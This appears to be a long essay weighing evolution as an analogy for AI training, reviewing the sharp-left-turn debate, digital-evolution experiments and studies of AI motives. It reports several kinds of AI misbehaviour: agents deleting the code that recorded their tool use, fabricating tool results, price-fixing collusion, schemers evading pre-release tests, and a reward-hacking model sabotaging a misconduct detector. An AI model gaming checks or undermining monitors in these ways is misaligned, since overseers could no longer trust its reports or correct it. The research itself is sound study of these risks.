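In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson (2025) summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's book as holding that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. On its own, that is a reason to be unsure what an AI will want. An argument for extinction must also show that nearly every goal an AI might plausibly acquire would leave no room for people, which returns us to the disputes over random goals and instrumental convergence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the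 book, makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy and never state a theory that data could test.

### Learning in a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and neuroscience, argued in 2021, and again in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), that the usual comparison matches up the wrong things. Natural selection changes genes. Genes build a brain that learns and give it inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, but they don't contain what a person knows. Byrnes therefore compares the genome to a developer's program, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a model. Evolution then corresponds only to developers trying out different settings for the program.

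| | Natural selection | Learning in a human lifetime | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | The model's weights |
| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | Inborn rewards, such as pleasure and relief from pain | Scores that developers choose |
| How often feedback arrives | Once a generation | Constantly | With every batch of training data |
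| Who can step in | Nobody | Parents and teachers, who can't change the inborn rewards | Developers, who can test the model, partly inspect it and train it again |

If the middle column is the right comparison, it matters that adults mostly don't want whatever their brains reward. Byrnes observes that he doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would be very rewarding. He is echoing Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, but need not make the learner want the reward itself. An AI trained on a score may therefore never care about scores, just as people don't care about their genes. This makes an AI less likely to be obsessed with its own score, but leaves open what it would want instead.

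The researcher Quintin Pope uses the same distinction to reject the contraception argument altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that each person learns from scratch in the world they grow up in, so evolution did not train humans on the savannah and then release them into a world of supermarkets. He compares ancient and modern people to two models that started from the same code and trained on different data, so he would expect them to behave differently.

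That reply works well for ice cream but less well for contraception. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. But many of the women who took the birth control pill when it went on sale in 1960 had done most of their learning before it existed, and they used it in a way that reduced their fitness. Pope can still answer that nothing in those women's lives had rewarded them for fitness itself. The pill, then, shows that learners rewarded for a proxy will pursue the proxy. For AI, this is more a warning about badly chosen scores than about training that fails to produce the goal a well-chosen score rewards.

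### What made humans so powerful so quickly

Pope also proposes an explanation for the human leap in ability that, if correct, would make the leap a poor guide to AI. When most animals die, almost everything they have learned is lost. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Humans preserve some of what they learn by teaching their children. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

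Pope thinks no sudden change in the brain is needed to explain the leap. AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on, because they already use most of their computing power to train large models, and those models learn from what people have written. To repeat the human case, he says, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards did not include human aims, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps and then concluding that cars tend to explode.

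Pope concludes that forecasts of AI progress shouldn't refer to evolution at all, even as an illustration. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that hardly any argument from past cases would meet this standard, because we can usually find some mechanism in the old case that is missing from the new one. Mowshowitz is right that the rule is too strict. But we do have less reason to expect an outcome to recur when the mechanism that explains it is missing, and Pope's explanation is fairly good.

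Byrnes thinks passing ideas on is only part of the explanation, because people also have to tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. Byrnes judged in early 2025 that the AI models then available couldn't do all of this to any significant degree. AI has since proved famous conjectures, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof, and no such checker exists for moral philosophy or running a company. Byrnes expects an AI that could do all this in every field to keep discovering new options for itself, as humans did. He thinks the transition will probably be more gradual than a single training run.

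Pope agrees that progress could become very fast, either because AIs do AI research or because they collect their own training data. He expects people to cope better with these changes than with a repeat of human evolution, since they can run experiments on both beforehand. He also lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the advances to conflict seriously with any of the methods. That is some evidence about ordinary progress, but Soares's prediction concerns a much larger jump than an advance such as a more efficient way to store numbers.

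### A designer who comes back to look

Byrnes thinks the most important difference between human evolution and AI training is that nobody supervised human evolution. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns, a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar. She tries them out in Africa until they do well, then leaves them alone until 2025.

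She comes back to find astrology, open-world video games and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. None of her tests could have revealed this, because the things people now choose between didn't exist then. Byrnes expects AI to surprise developers in the same way if they let it invent things unwatched for long periods. But developers can check an AI's work as it goes along and correct it, rather than leaving it alone for 100,000 years.

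Some researchers expect supervision to work well because people can judge results they couldn't produce. Byrnes attributes this argument to Beren Millidge and Pope, and gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. If an AI can learn this kind of preference, it has guidance about things nobody yet knows how to do. One reader of Byrnes's essay adds that if abilities grow smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and fix any gaps they find before the next. Byrnes replies, uncharitably by his own account, that this amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

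Much of this dispute therefore depends on how much AI systems will do without people. If people review every important new idea an AI has, they can say what they think before the AI acts on it. If competition leads companies to stop checking, as Hendrycks expects, the AI's situation becomes more like that of Ev's humans.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares what happens inside training to dog breeding, whereas Boudry and Friederich use dogs to describe how companies choose among finished systems. Breeders decided which behaviour to reward, and dogs now have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and respond to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Gradient descent should work better than breeding because it adjusts every weight towards the rewarded behaviour, while a breeder has to wait for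 useful traits to appear by chance. A language model can also represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome contains.

The same essay includes a good argument against relying on the example of dogs. A superintelligent dog that loved its owners might replace humanity with better owners, who would play with it all day. Its affection would be real, but for something slightly different from us. The essay also accepts that a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it too.

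### Have people really abandoned fitness?

The pessimistic comparison assumes that humans turned out badly by evolution's standard, and several writers deny this. Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that fitness only measures how strongly selection acts on a trait, so it was never a goal that humans could fail to achieve. As Byrnes summarises Sotala's essay, selection gave people a liking for sweet food and sex, which they still have. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace go further, also by Byrnes's summary, and argue that humans have done well by evolution's standard, because they haven't died out, most of them still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets.

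Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *A lot of people want kids* that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, from roughly three or four to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions. But births are a misleading measure, because a large share of children used to die young. For most of prehistory the human population barely grew, so the average woman had about two children who lived to have children themselves. Women worldwide now have slightly more than two children on average, and nearly all of them survive. By this measure, people today are close to the historical norm, and the world population is about eight billion.

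A population of eight billion doesn't show that people pursue fitness, because fitness is relative and they can't all be fitter than average. A better test is whether individuals take easy chances to leave more descendants, and they mostly don't. Bostrom notes that few men donate to sperm banks, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the banks have to pay donors. Our ancestors raised about as many children as they could, but many people now stop at one or two when they could afford more.

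Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with some other material and prevents every disease. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome it, which suggests that parents love their children and not their children's genes. Byrnes calls it silly to ask whether Ev, a personification of natural selection, would mind, because we can give her any wishes we like. Natural selection itself has no wishes, so there is no fact about exactly how far humans have strayed from them. AI developers do have intentions, so they can at least ask whether a model fulfils them.

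Some people organise their lives around having descendants. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* gives examples such as choosing a partner for health and parenting, and predicts that such people will become the majority, because sex drive and status no longer produce many children. *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF*, a comment on a related essay by Soares, adds that selection is still at work but that the past century has changed too fast for it to keep up. If so, the gap between human desires and fitness may close again over many generations. Developers can similarly retrain a model whose proxies have stopped working, if they notice in time and the model can't prevent it.

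### Kindness as a by-product

It is fortunate for social welfare that evolution didn't produce people who care only about fitness. Such people would help strangers only when doing so increased their fitness. Real people send money to victims of distant earthquakes and campaign against cruelty to animals. One could conclude that imperfect training is nothing to fear, since a harsh process not directed at anyone's welfare produced creatures who care a good deal about the welfare of others.

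Yudkowsky and Soares are equally glad that people turned out this way, but they think it took a series of accidents. They suggest in *Human Values Are Contingent* that our ancestors predicted other people's behaviour by using their own brains as a model. Imagining another person's experience wasn't fully separate from feeling it, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Culture then extended this concern to more people. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God with an important part in ending slavery. They say they would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. An AI doesn't have a human body, and it doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it can use to imagine ours.

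*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives another reason for pessimism, based on the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and has to specify an entire brain. The paper argues that this limit favoured simple solutions, and that the simplest way to make someone look like a good friend was to make them one. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. A large language model has far more space. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about a thousand times as much room as the genome. Gradient descent could therefore produce a model that convincingly appears friendly but isn't.

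Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who care about one another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict such writing without caring, just as one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. This is true of a model that only predicts text. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* emphasises later training, in which developers reward a model for acting on what it has learned, for example by gently correcting a distressed user's false beliefs. Researchers can test whether the resulting kindness lasts in new situations.

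The appeal to accidents also weakens the rest of the analogy. If human kindness depended on details of our history that AI doesn't share, human indifference to fitness may have depended on such details too. For example, selection couldn't make our ancestors want to pass on their genes because nobody had the concept of a gene, but a modern language model understands its developers' aims quite well before they finish training it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that unpredictable results are what worry them. Unpredictability is a reasonable ground for caution, but it supports much less confidence about the outcome than their title expresses.

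### Evolution as a reason to doubt human values

The argument so far assumes that human values are the right ones for an AI to have. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask whether evolution gives us reason to doubt them. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Philosophers who make "evolutionary debunking arguments" say that natural selection resembles the pill, because it shaped our values according to their effect on reproduction, not whether they were correct.

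Some of these arguments have narrow targets. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer aim theirs at self-interest and think impartial concern for everyone survives. François Jaquet aims his at our preference for our own species. If Jaquet is right, an AI that faithfully served ordinary human preferences would inherit an unjustified bias against animals, and it might be good for human welfare but bad for the welfare of everyone affected, animals included. Other arguments, such as those of Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, target moral values in general.

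Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments could cause problems at several stages of AI alignment. If one debunked all our values, developers would have no values to aim for. Telling an AI to follow whichever moral theory is true wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement. Narrower arguments could change which values developers ought to choose. An AI with good values might also be convinced by a debunking argument and abandon them, even if the argument was unsound.

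They consider the sweeping arguments the least plausible, but they think developers should take the whole group of arguments into account when deciding how much confidence to place in each moral view. Like Hendrycks, they favour giving an AI a kind of parliament of moral views. This is sensible, though it can't correct a defect that all the views share.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer exempt impartial concern from evolutionary debunking, but this conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's account of its origin. If concern for strangers is a by-product of how our ancestors predicted one another, it has an evolutionary explanation too, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer need some further reason to exempt it. These arguments also give us no grounds to defer to an AI's values over our own. Training rewards answers that people or programs score highly, and nothing guarantees that these scores track moral truth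 any better than reproductive success did.

### How much a single case can support

Humans are the only general intelligence evolution is known to have produced, but one case is enough to show that a process can select for one result, get it reliably for a very long time, and still produce minds that care about something else. Anyone who thinks good scores in training guarantee good goals has to explain why the human case is different.

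A single case is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Suppose such processes produce minds whose goals diverge from what the process selected for at some unknown rate, and we treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Observing one divergence in one trial raises the estimated chance of another from one half to two thirds, but still leaves a 25% probability that divergence happens less than half the time. This calculation also assumes that human evolution and AI training are examples of the same kind of process, which Byrnes and Pope give good reasons to doubt.

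The case for a sharp left turn is weaker still, since it requires AI to repeat the speed of the human leap as well as the divergence of goals, and culture may explain the speed. The human example is ambiguous about welfare. Our goals became kinder to strangers as they diverged from fitness, but people have also driven many other species to extinction without bearing them ill will.

Human upbringing offers billions more cases, and it resembles training more closely than evolution does. Most people grow up caring about at least some others, although their inborn rewards sometimes favour cruelty. But these cases aren't independent, because the learners all have almost the same genes and were raised by other humans, so they are weak evidence about how a very different learner would turn out. To find that out, developers can train the same model repeatedly with different rewards and see what it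 pursues when the rewards stop.

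## Experiments with evolving programs and populations of AI agents

Human evolution happened once, but researchers can run evolution in a computer as often as they like and change the rules between runs. In the oldest experiments of this kind, short programs copy themselves, while in the newest, the code or written instructions around a language model evolve.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held programs that copied themselves. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. This ancestor measured its own length, claimed a free block of memory and copied itself into it, one instruction at a time. Each copy then got its own share of processor time and did the same. Once about 375 copies had filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting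 programs to make room, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Copying slightly altered about one in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions.

Ray gave the programs no score and no task. He expected programs free to evolve to find ways to exploit one another that no designer would have thought of, and they soon did. A program in Tierra couldn't overwrite another program's code, but it could read and run it. One small change to the ancestor turned a marker in the middle of the program into the marker for its end. The altered program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine and reproduced by running a neighbour's. These parasites did their hosts no direct harm, but they outcompeted them for space. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

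Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could get around it. "Hyper-parasites" appeared later. When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of these could reproduce only in groups, by relying on one another's code, and cheats then invaded the groups.

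Both selfishness and cooperation therefore emerged in Tierra, and the cooperation arose among relatives, as Hamilton's rule would predict. None of the programs had a drive to exploit anything, which counts against the idea that software must acquire animal-like motives before it can behave selfishly in Hendrycks's sense.

Ray's rules influenced what evolved, even though no breeder selected the programs. Short programs have an advantage if every program gets the same amount of processor time, but not if time is proportional to length. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Ray ran the programs on a simulated computer because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code might be hard to eradicate.

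### Why parasites keep coming back

*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes experiments with programs that copy one another instead of themselves. In the system used, Stringmol, a parasite is a program that others can copy but that can't copy them. It needs no copying code, so it can be very short, and short programs take less time to copy. In earlier experiments, where any program could meet any other, parasites quickly wiped out all the programs, including themselves. The 2021 experiments put the programs on a grid where only neighbours could interact. Even then, 12 of the 20 runs ended in extinction. In the other eight, programs that copied others survived by spreading into empty space ahead of the parasites.

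The survivors evolved to waste time as a defence against parasites. Suppose copying takes one step per symbol, a normal program has 60 symbols and a parasite has 20. The parasite then gets copied three times as fast. If every copying job begins with 60 useless steps, the times become 120 and 80 steps, and the parasite gets copied only one and a half times as fast. Some programs also evolved checks that a partner had to pass before they would copy it.

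New parasites kept getting past these checks because they were usually damaged offspring of the programs that had evolved the checks, so they inherited the code needed to pass. In one run, the checks eventually became so strict that parasites almost died out. Programs then did better without the checks and lost them, and parasites returned. Lo and Zhao's model has a similar cycle, in which people stop maintaining the skills to manage without AI once failures become rare. Unlike Stringmol's programs, people can keep up a defence on purpose. But a harmful AI system could, like the parasites, come from a trusted lineage and have the features that earned the trust.

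### Passing the test without doing the task

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gives programs extra processor time for solving small logic problems. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, tried to stop its programs from evolving faster reproduction. He had the system test each mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs, and the programs evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped them up, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by monitoring reproduction in the main environment.

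*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this and many similar stories from researchers. In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for how fast they moved, hoping they would learn to walk, and got tall creatures that fell over. In another, an evolving program meant to repair a faulty sorting routine made the routine return an empty list, which the test accepted because nothing in it was out of order.

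People remember and retell such stories because they are surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often selection goes wrong in this way. It does show that a program can evade a test without understanding it. Avida's programs evolved to do this because those that behaved differently when tested were the ones that survived.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have made it possible to evolve much more capable programs. The name of the Darwin Gödel Machine refers to an older theoretical idea, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only when it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that tells the model how to work and gives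 it tools. It starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and so are those with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it goes on to more.
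4. Agents that can still edit code join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents. The system discards the rest.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. The archive mattered a great deal, since a version that always modified its latest agent reached only 23% and one that always modified its best agent reached 39.7%. Some ancestors of the agent that reached 50% had done worse than their own parents.

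On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used for selection. It rose less on the full set of tasks, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so selecting agents by a small test exaggerated the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues chose the tests, the archive's rules and the method of picking parents. The agents couldn't change any of these or the weights of the language model. In these respects the system is closer to a breeding programme than to Tierra, as Boudry says in his dispute with Müller and colleagues.

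Breeding can still go wrong. Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the agents, in which the model sometimes claimed to have run software, and even made up the results, when it had run nothing. Their system inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had only imitated using one. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding the fault, and they couldn't see the checking code. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The fault was still there, but the test could no longer detect it. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code. Selection by score alone would have favoured the agent that cheated, much as Harris's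 model predicts when deceiving the evaluators adds to fitness.

Newer versions give the agents more control. In the original system, people wrote a fixed procedure that helped each parent decide what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure as well. Their agents improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and what they had learned about improving themselves also helped with grading answers to difficult mathematics problems. People still set the tests and, in the main experiments, the rules for picking parents. In a preliminary experiment, the system could also modify those rules, which gave it some control over selection. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, not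 just by the agent's own score.

### Generosity over ten generations

These coding agents did not interact with one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language-model agents would learn to cooperate over several generations. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could gain only through reputation. Donors could see how generous their partner had been in the previous round and some of what the partner's earlier partners had done.

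The richest half survived each generation. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. After ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had become much more generous on average, groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash had changed little, and groups of GPT-4o had become less generous. All three models are now old. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

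Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to destroy some of a partner's. Claude agents rarely did this, but they ended up with more resources than they did without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer.

Selection may not explain all of the increase in generosity. Claude might tend to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it revises one, in which case generosity would rise even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't rule this out.

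### A market that selected for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison that can separate the two effects. The researchers gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different written instructions and had them answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer, whether or not the answer was right. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions. Nobody told the agents how the market worked or how they were doing.

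One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. The first agents wrote about 309 tokens per question, so a typical one lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt within five rounds. By the end, agents' instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". They wrote 160 tokens on average, and their accuracy had fallen to 10%.

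In a third group, where removal and copying were random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but it suggests that Claude tends to make instructions more careful when it rewords them. In the market that charged for tokens, selection was strong enough to overcome any such tendency.

Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get long sums right, so selecting for brevity also selected for mistakes, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues note that agents that take money for useless answers resemble Hendrycks's selfish systems, even though no agent was pursuing its own interest. Real customers would soon stop paying for bad arithmetic, but they might take longer to notice bad legal or medical advice, and most AI companies have a reason to use fewer tokens.

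### Pairs and crowds

Two more experiments from 2026 tested newer models and got seemingly opposite results. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. He had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In populations of 12, more successful types then produced more copies until only one type was left.

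When the three types started out equally common, the aggressive type took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. With no advantage or disadvantage, it would have taken over in a third of them. When aggressive agents made up two thirds of the starting population and each move had a 10% chance of going wrong, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would have given them 67%, and they beat that figure in only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Mistakes and an aggressive majority mostly removed the advantage of cooperating, but they gave aggressive agents little advantage.

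*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant told to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The assistants played strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, in groups of 4 or 64. Users tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone whose assistant earned more. In the public goods game, the group doubles every contribution and shares the result equally. In the collective risk game, a disaster strikes unless half the group pays to prevent it. In the common resource game, taking too much destroys a shared stock. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the players' total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

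| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The arithmetic of the public goods game helps explain the difference. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 in a group of 4, but only 2 ÷ 64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing is therefore almost twice as large in the larger group. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who do very well and attract imitators. If half the population cooperates, about 1 in 16 groups of 4 will be all cooperators, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

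Group size and anonymity probably explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In Zúñiga Bolívar's matches, a player could punish the partner who had cheated it. Willis and colleagues' players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't punish a cheat without also hurting everyone else. Reputation, contracts or penalties might prevent the collapse, and Willis and colleagues recommend looking for such measures. Agents could also make their own rules, as in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), where they propose norms and vote on them. Whether a norm that benefits the group emerges also depends on the model and the wording of the prompts.

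### From small worlds to capable agents

The language-model games test which strategies spread, but provide little evidence about what an AI would want. Willis and colleagues told their agents to be selfish or altruistic, and Vallinder and Hughes told theirs to finish with as many units as possible. A system that had formed its own goals in training might play quite differently.

Cooperation in these games also takes place only among the players and affects no one else. If two AI sellers agreed to keep prices high, they would count as cooperating, even though their customers would pay more. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which agents learned to fix prices, using guidance from another language model to coordinate. Vallinder and Hughes see the same problem and ask how to build agents that cooperate when this benefits people but refuse to collude against them. To measure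 social welfare, such games would have to include outsiders and count their losses.

Results for particular models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst in the 2024 donor game, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, though the games also differed. Willis and colleagues used small, cheap models with fixed strategies and no way to communicate. More capable agents could negotiate, check one another's code and enforce agreements, which might save a group of 64 from ruin. They could also use these abilities to collude against people or recognise when they are being tested.

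Greater intelligence is less likely to change what happened in Avida and in the test for made-up results. In both, variants that defeated the check did better than variants that did what the researchers wanted, and in Avida this took no intelligence. A more capable agent would have more ways to defeat a check, including some its designers hadn't thought of. But both Ofria and Zhang's team could find the cheats because they had complete records and could stop the process at any time. Developers who keep both advantages can correct their tests as they go, as Ofria did twice.

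## Experiments on the goals that training instils

Researchers wrote goals into the instructions of the agents in those games and markets. To see what goals training instils, researchers have to reward a system for one thing and then find out what it pursues when circumstances change. In a well-known early experiment, an agent in a video game earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

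Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The experiment produced the kind of failure that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined in a maze, where an agent might learn to seek red things instead of doors. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so nothing in training could favour one over the other. The experiment shows that training can instil a proxy goal in a system with no evolutionary past, though one small agent can't show how often this happens. Developers can solve the problem in a game this simple by moving the coin around, but they don't know everything that correlates with a high score for a language model.

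### Several motives, one score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to predict which motives training will produce. They treat an AI model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high-scoring behaviour. The patterns compete within a single model, and a pattern is fit if it leads to behaviour that increases its own influence.

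A motive, in this sense, is a pattern that pushes the model toward actions it predicts will bring about some result. It needn't involve feelings, a self or a long-term plan, so a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code would count. This definition avoids most of Boudry's objection that AI systems want "nothing much", because the claim is only about what the systems do.

Suppose developers train a coding agent on tasks with automatic tests, and a few of the tests are faulty. An agent that wants what its developers want will write correct code and fail the faulty tests. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three other kinds of motive that could lead an agent to pass every test.

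| Motive | Why it scores well in training | What it would probably do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking, such as wanting high scores or wanting developers to release it | Passing every test, faulty or not, serves its goal | Go on doing whatever it expects graders or developers to favour |
| Scheming, or wanting some long-term result such as more paperclips | It needs influence after training, and high scores are the way to get it | Try to gain lasting power |
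| A patchwork of narrow motives, each suited to certain tasks | Together they cover every task in training | Depends on the patchwork, and may look much like its behaviour in training |
| Doing what the developers intended | It loses marks only where the scoring is faulty | Follow the developers' wishes |

Developers also test models before release, which affects which models are selected. They could truthfully offer a model a high score for doing something harmful. A model that wants only high scores would accept, even if it knew they would retrain it afterwards. A schemer would refuse, to protect its chance of release. Such tests remove simple score-seekers but can leave schemers in place. Schemers have weaknesses too, because they might mistake a trap for a real opportunity, or give up influence for some other route to their goal.

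The outcome depends on how likely each motive is to form in the first place, as well as on its fitness. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which counts in favour of scheming. This argument counts goals, so it has the same weakness as the counting arguments about power. Fitness-seeking has the advantage of speed, because a model that simply wants a high score doesn't have to work out how the score will serve a long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar case. Narrow habits are faster still, but they fail on unfamiliar tasks. The intended motive may have an early advantage, because developers describe it to the model at length.

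An invented example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the intended motive begins with nine times as much influence as score-seeking, and each stage of training raises the relative influence of score-seeking by 4%. The intended motive still has 80% of their combined influence after 20 stages, but only 15% after 100. Mallen and Shlegeris think current models remain fairly close to what they learned from human writing, partly because many never try the shortcuts that training would have rewarded. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* fits this view. It found that most safety-related traits of Gemini, Google's family of models, came from early training on text and sample answers rather than from later training by reward. It warns that this may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

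### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as interfering with a test instead of solving the problem. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern AI agents often do this, and sometimes mention the instruction not to cheat while ignoring it. Reward hacking on its own is a fault in the scoring, but the evolutionary worry is that a model rewarded for cheating on code will acquire a broader motive and misbehave elsewhere.

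Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this in November 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it by reward on tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the training tasks. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. After further training on human ratings, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, as one would expect from a patchwork of motives.

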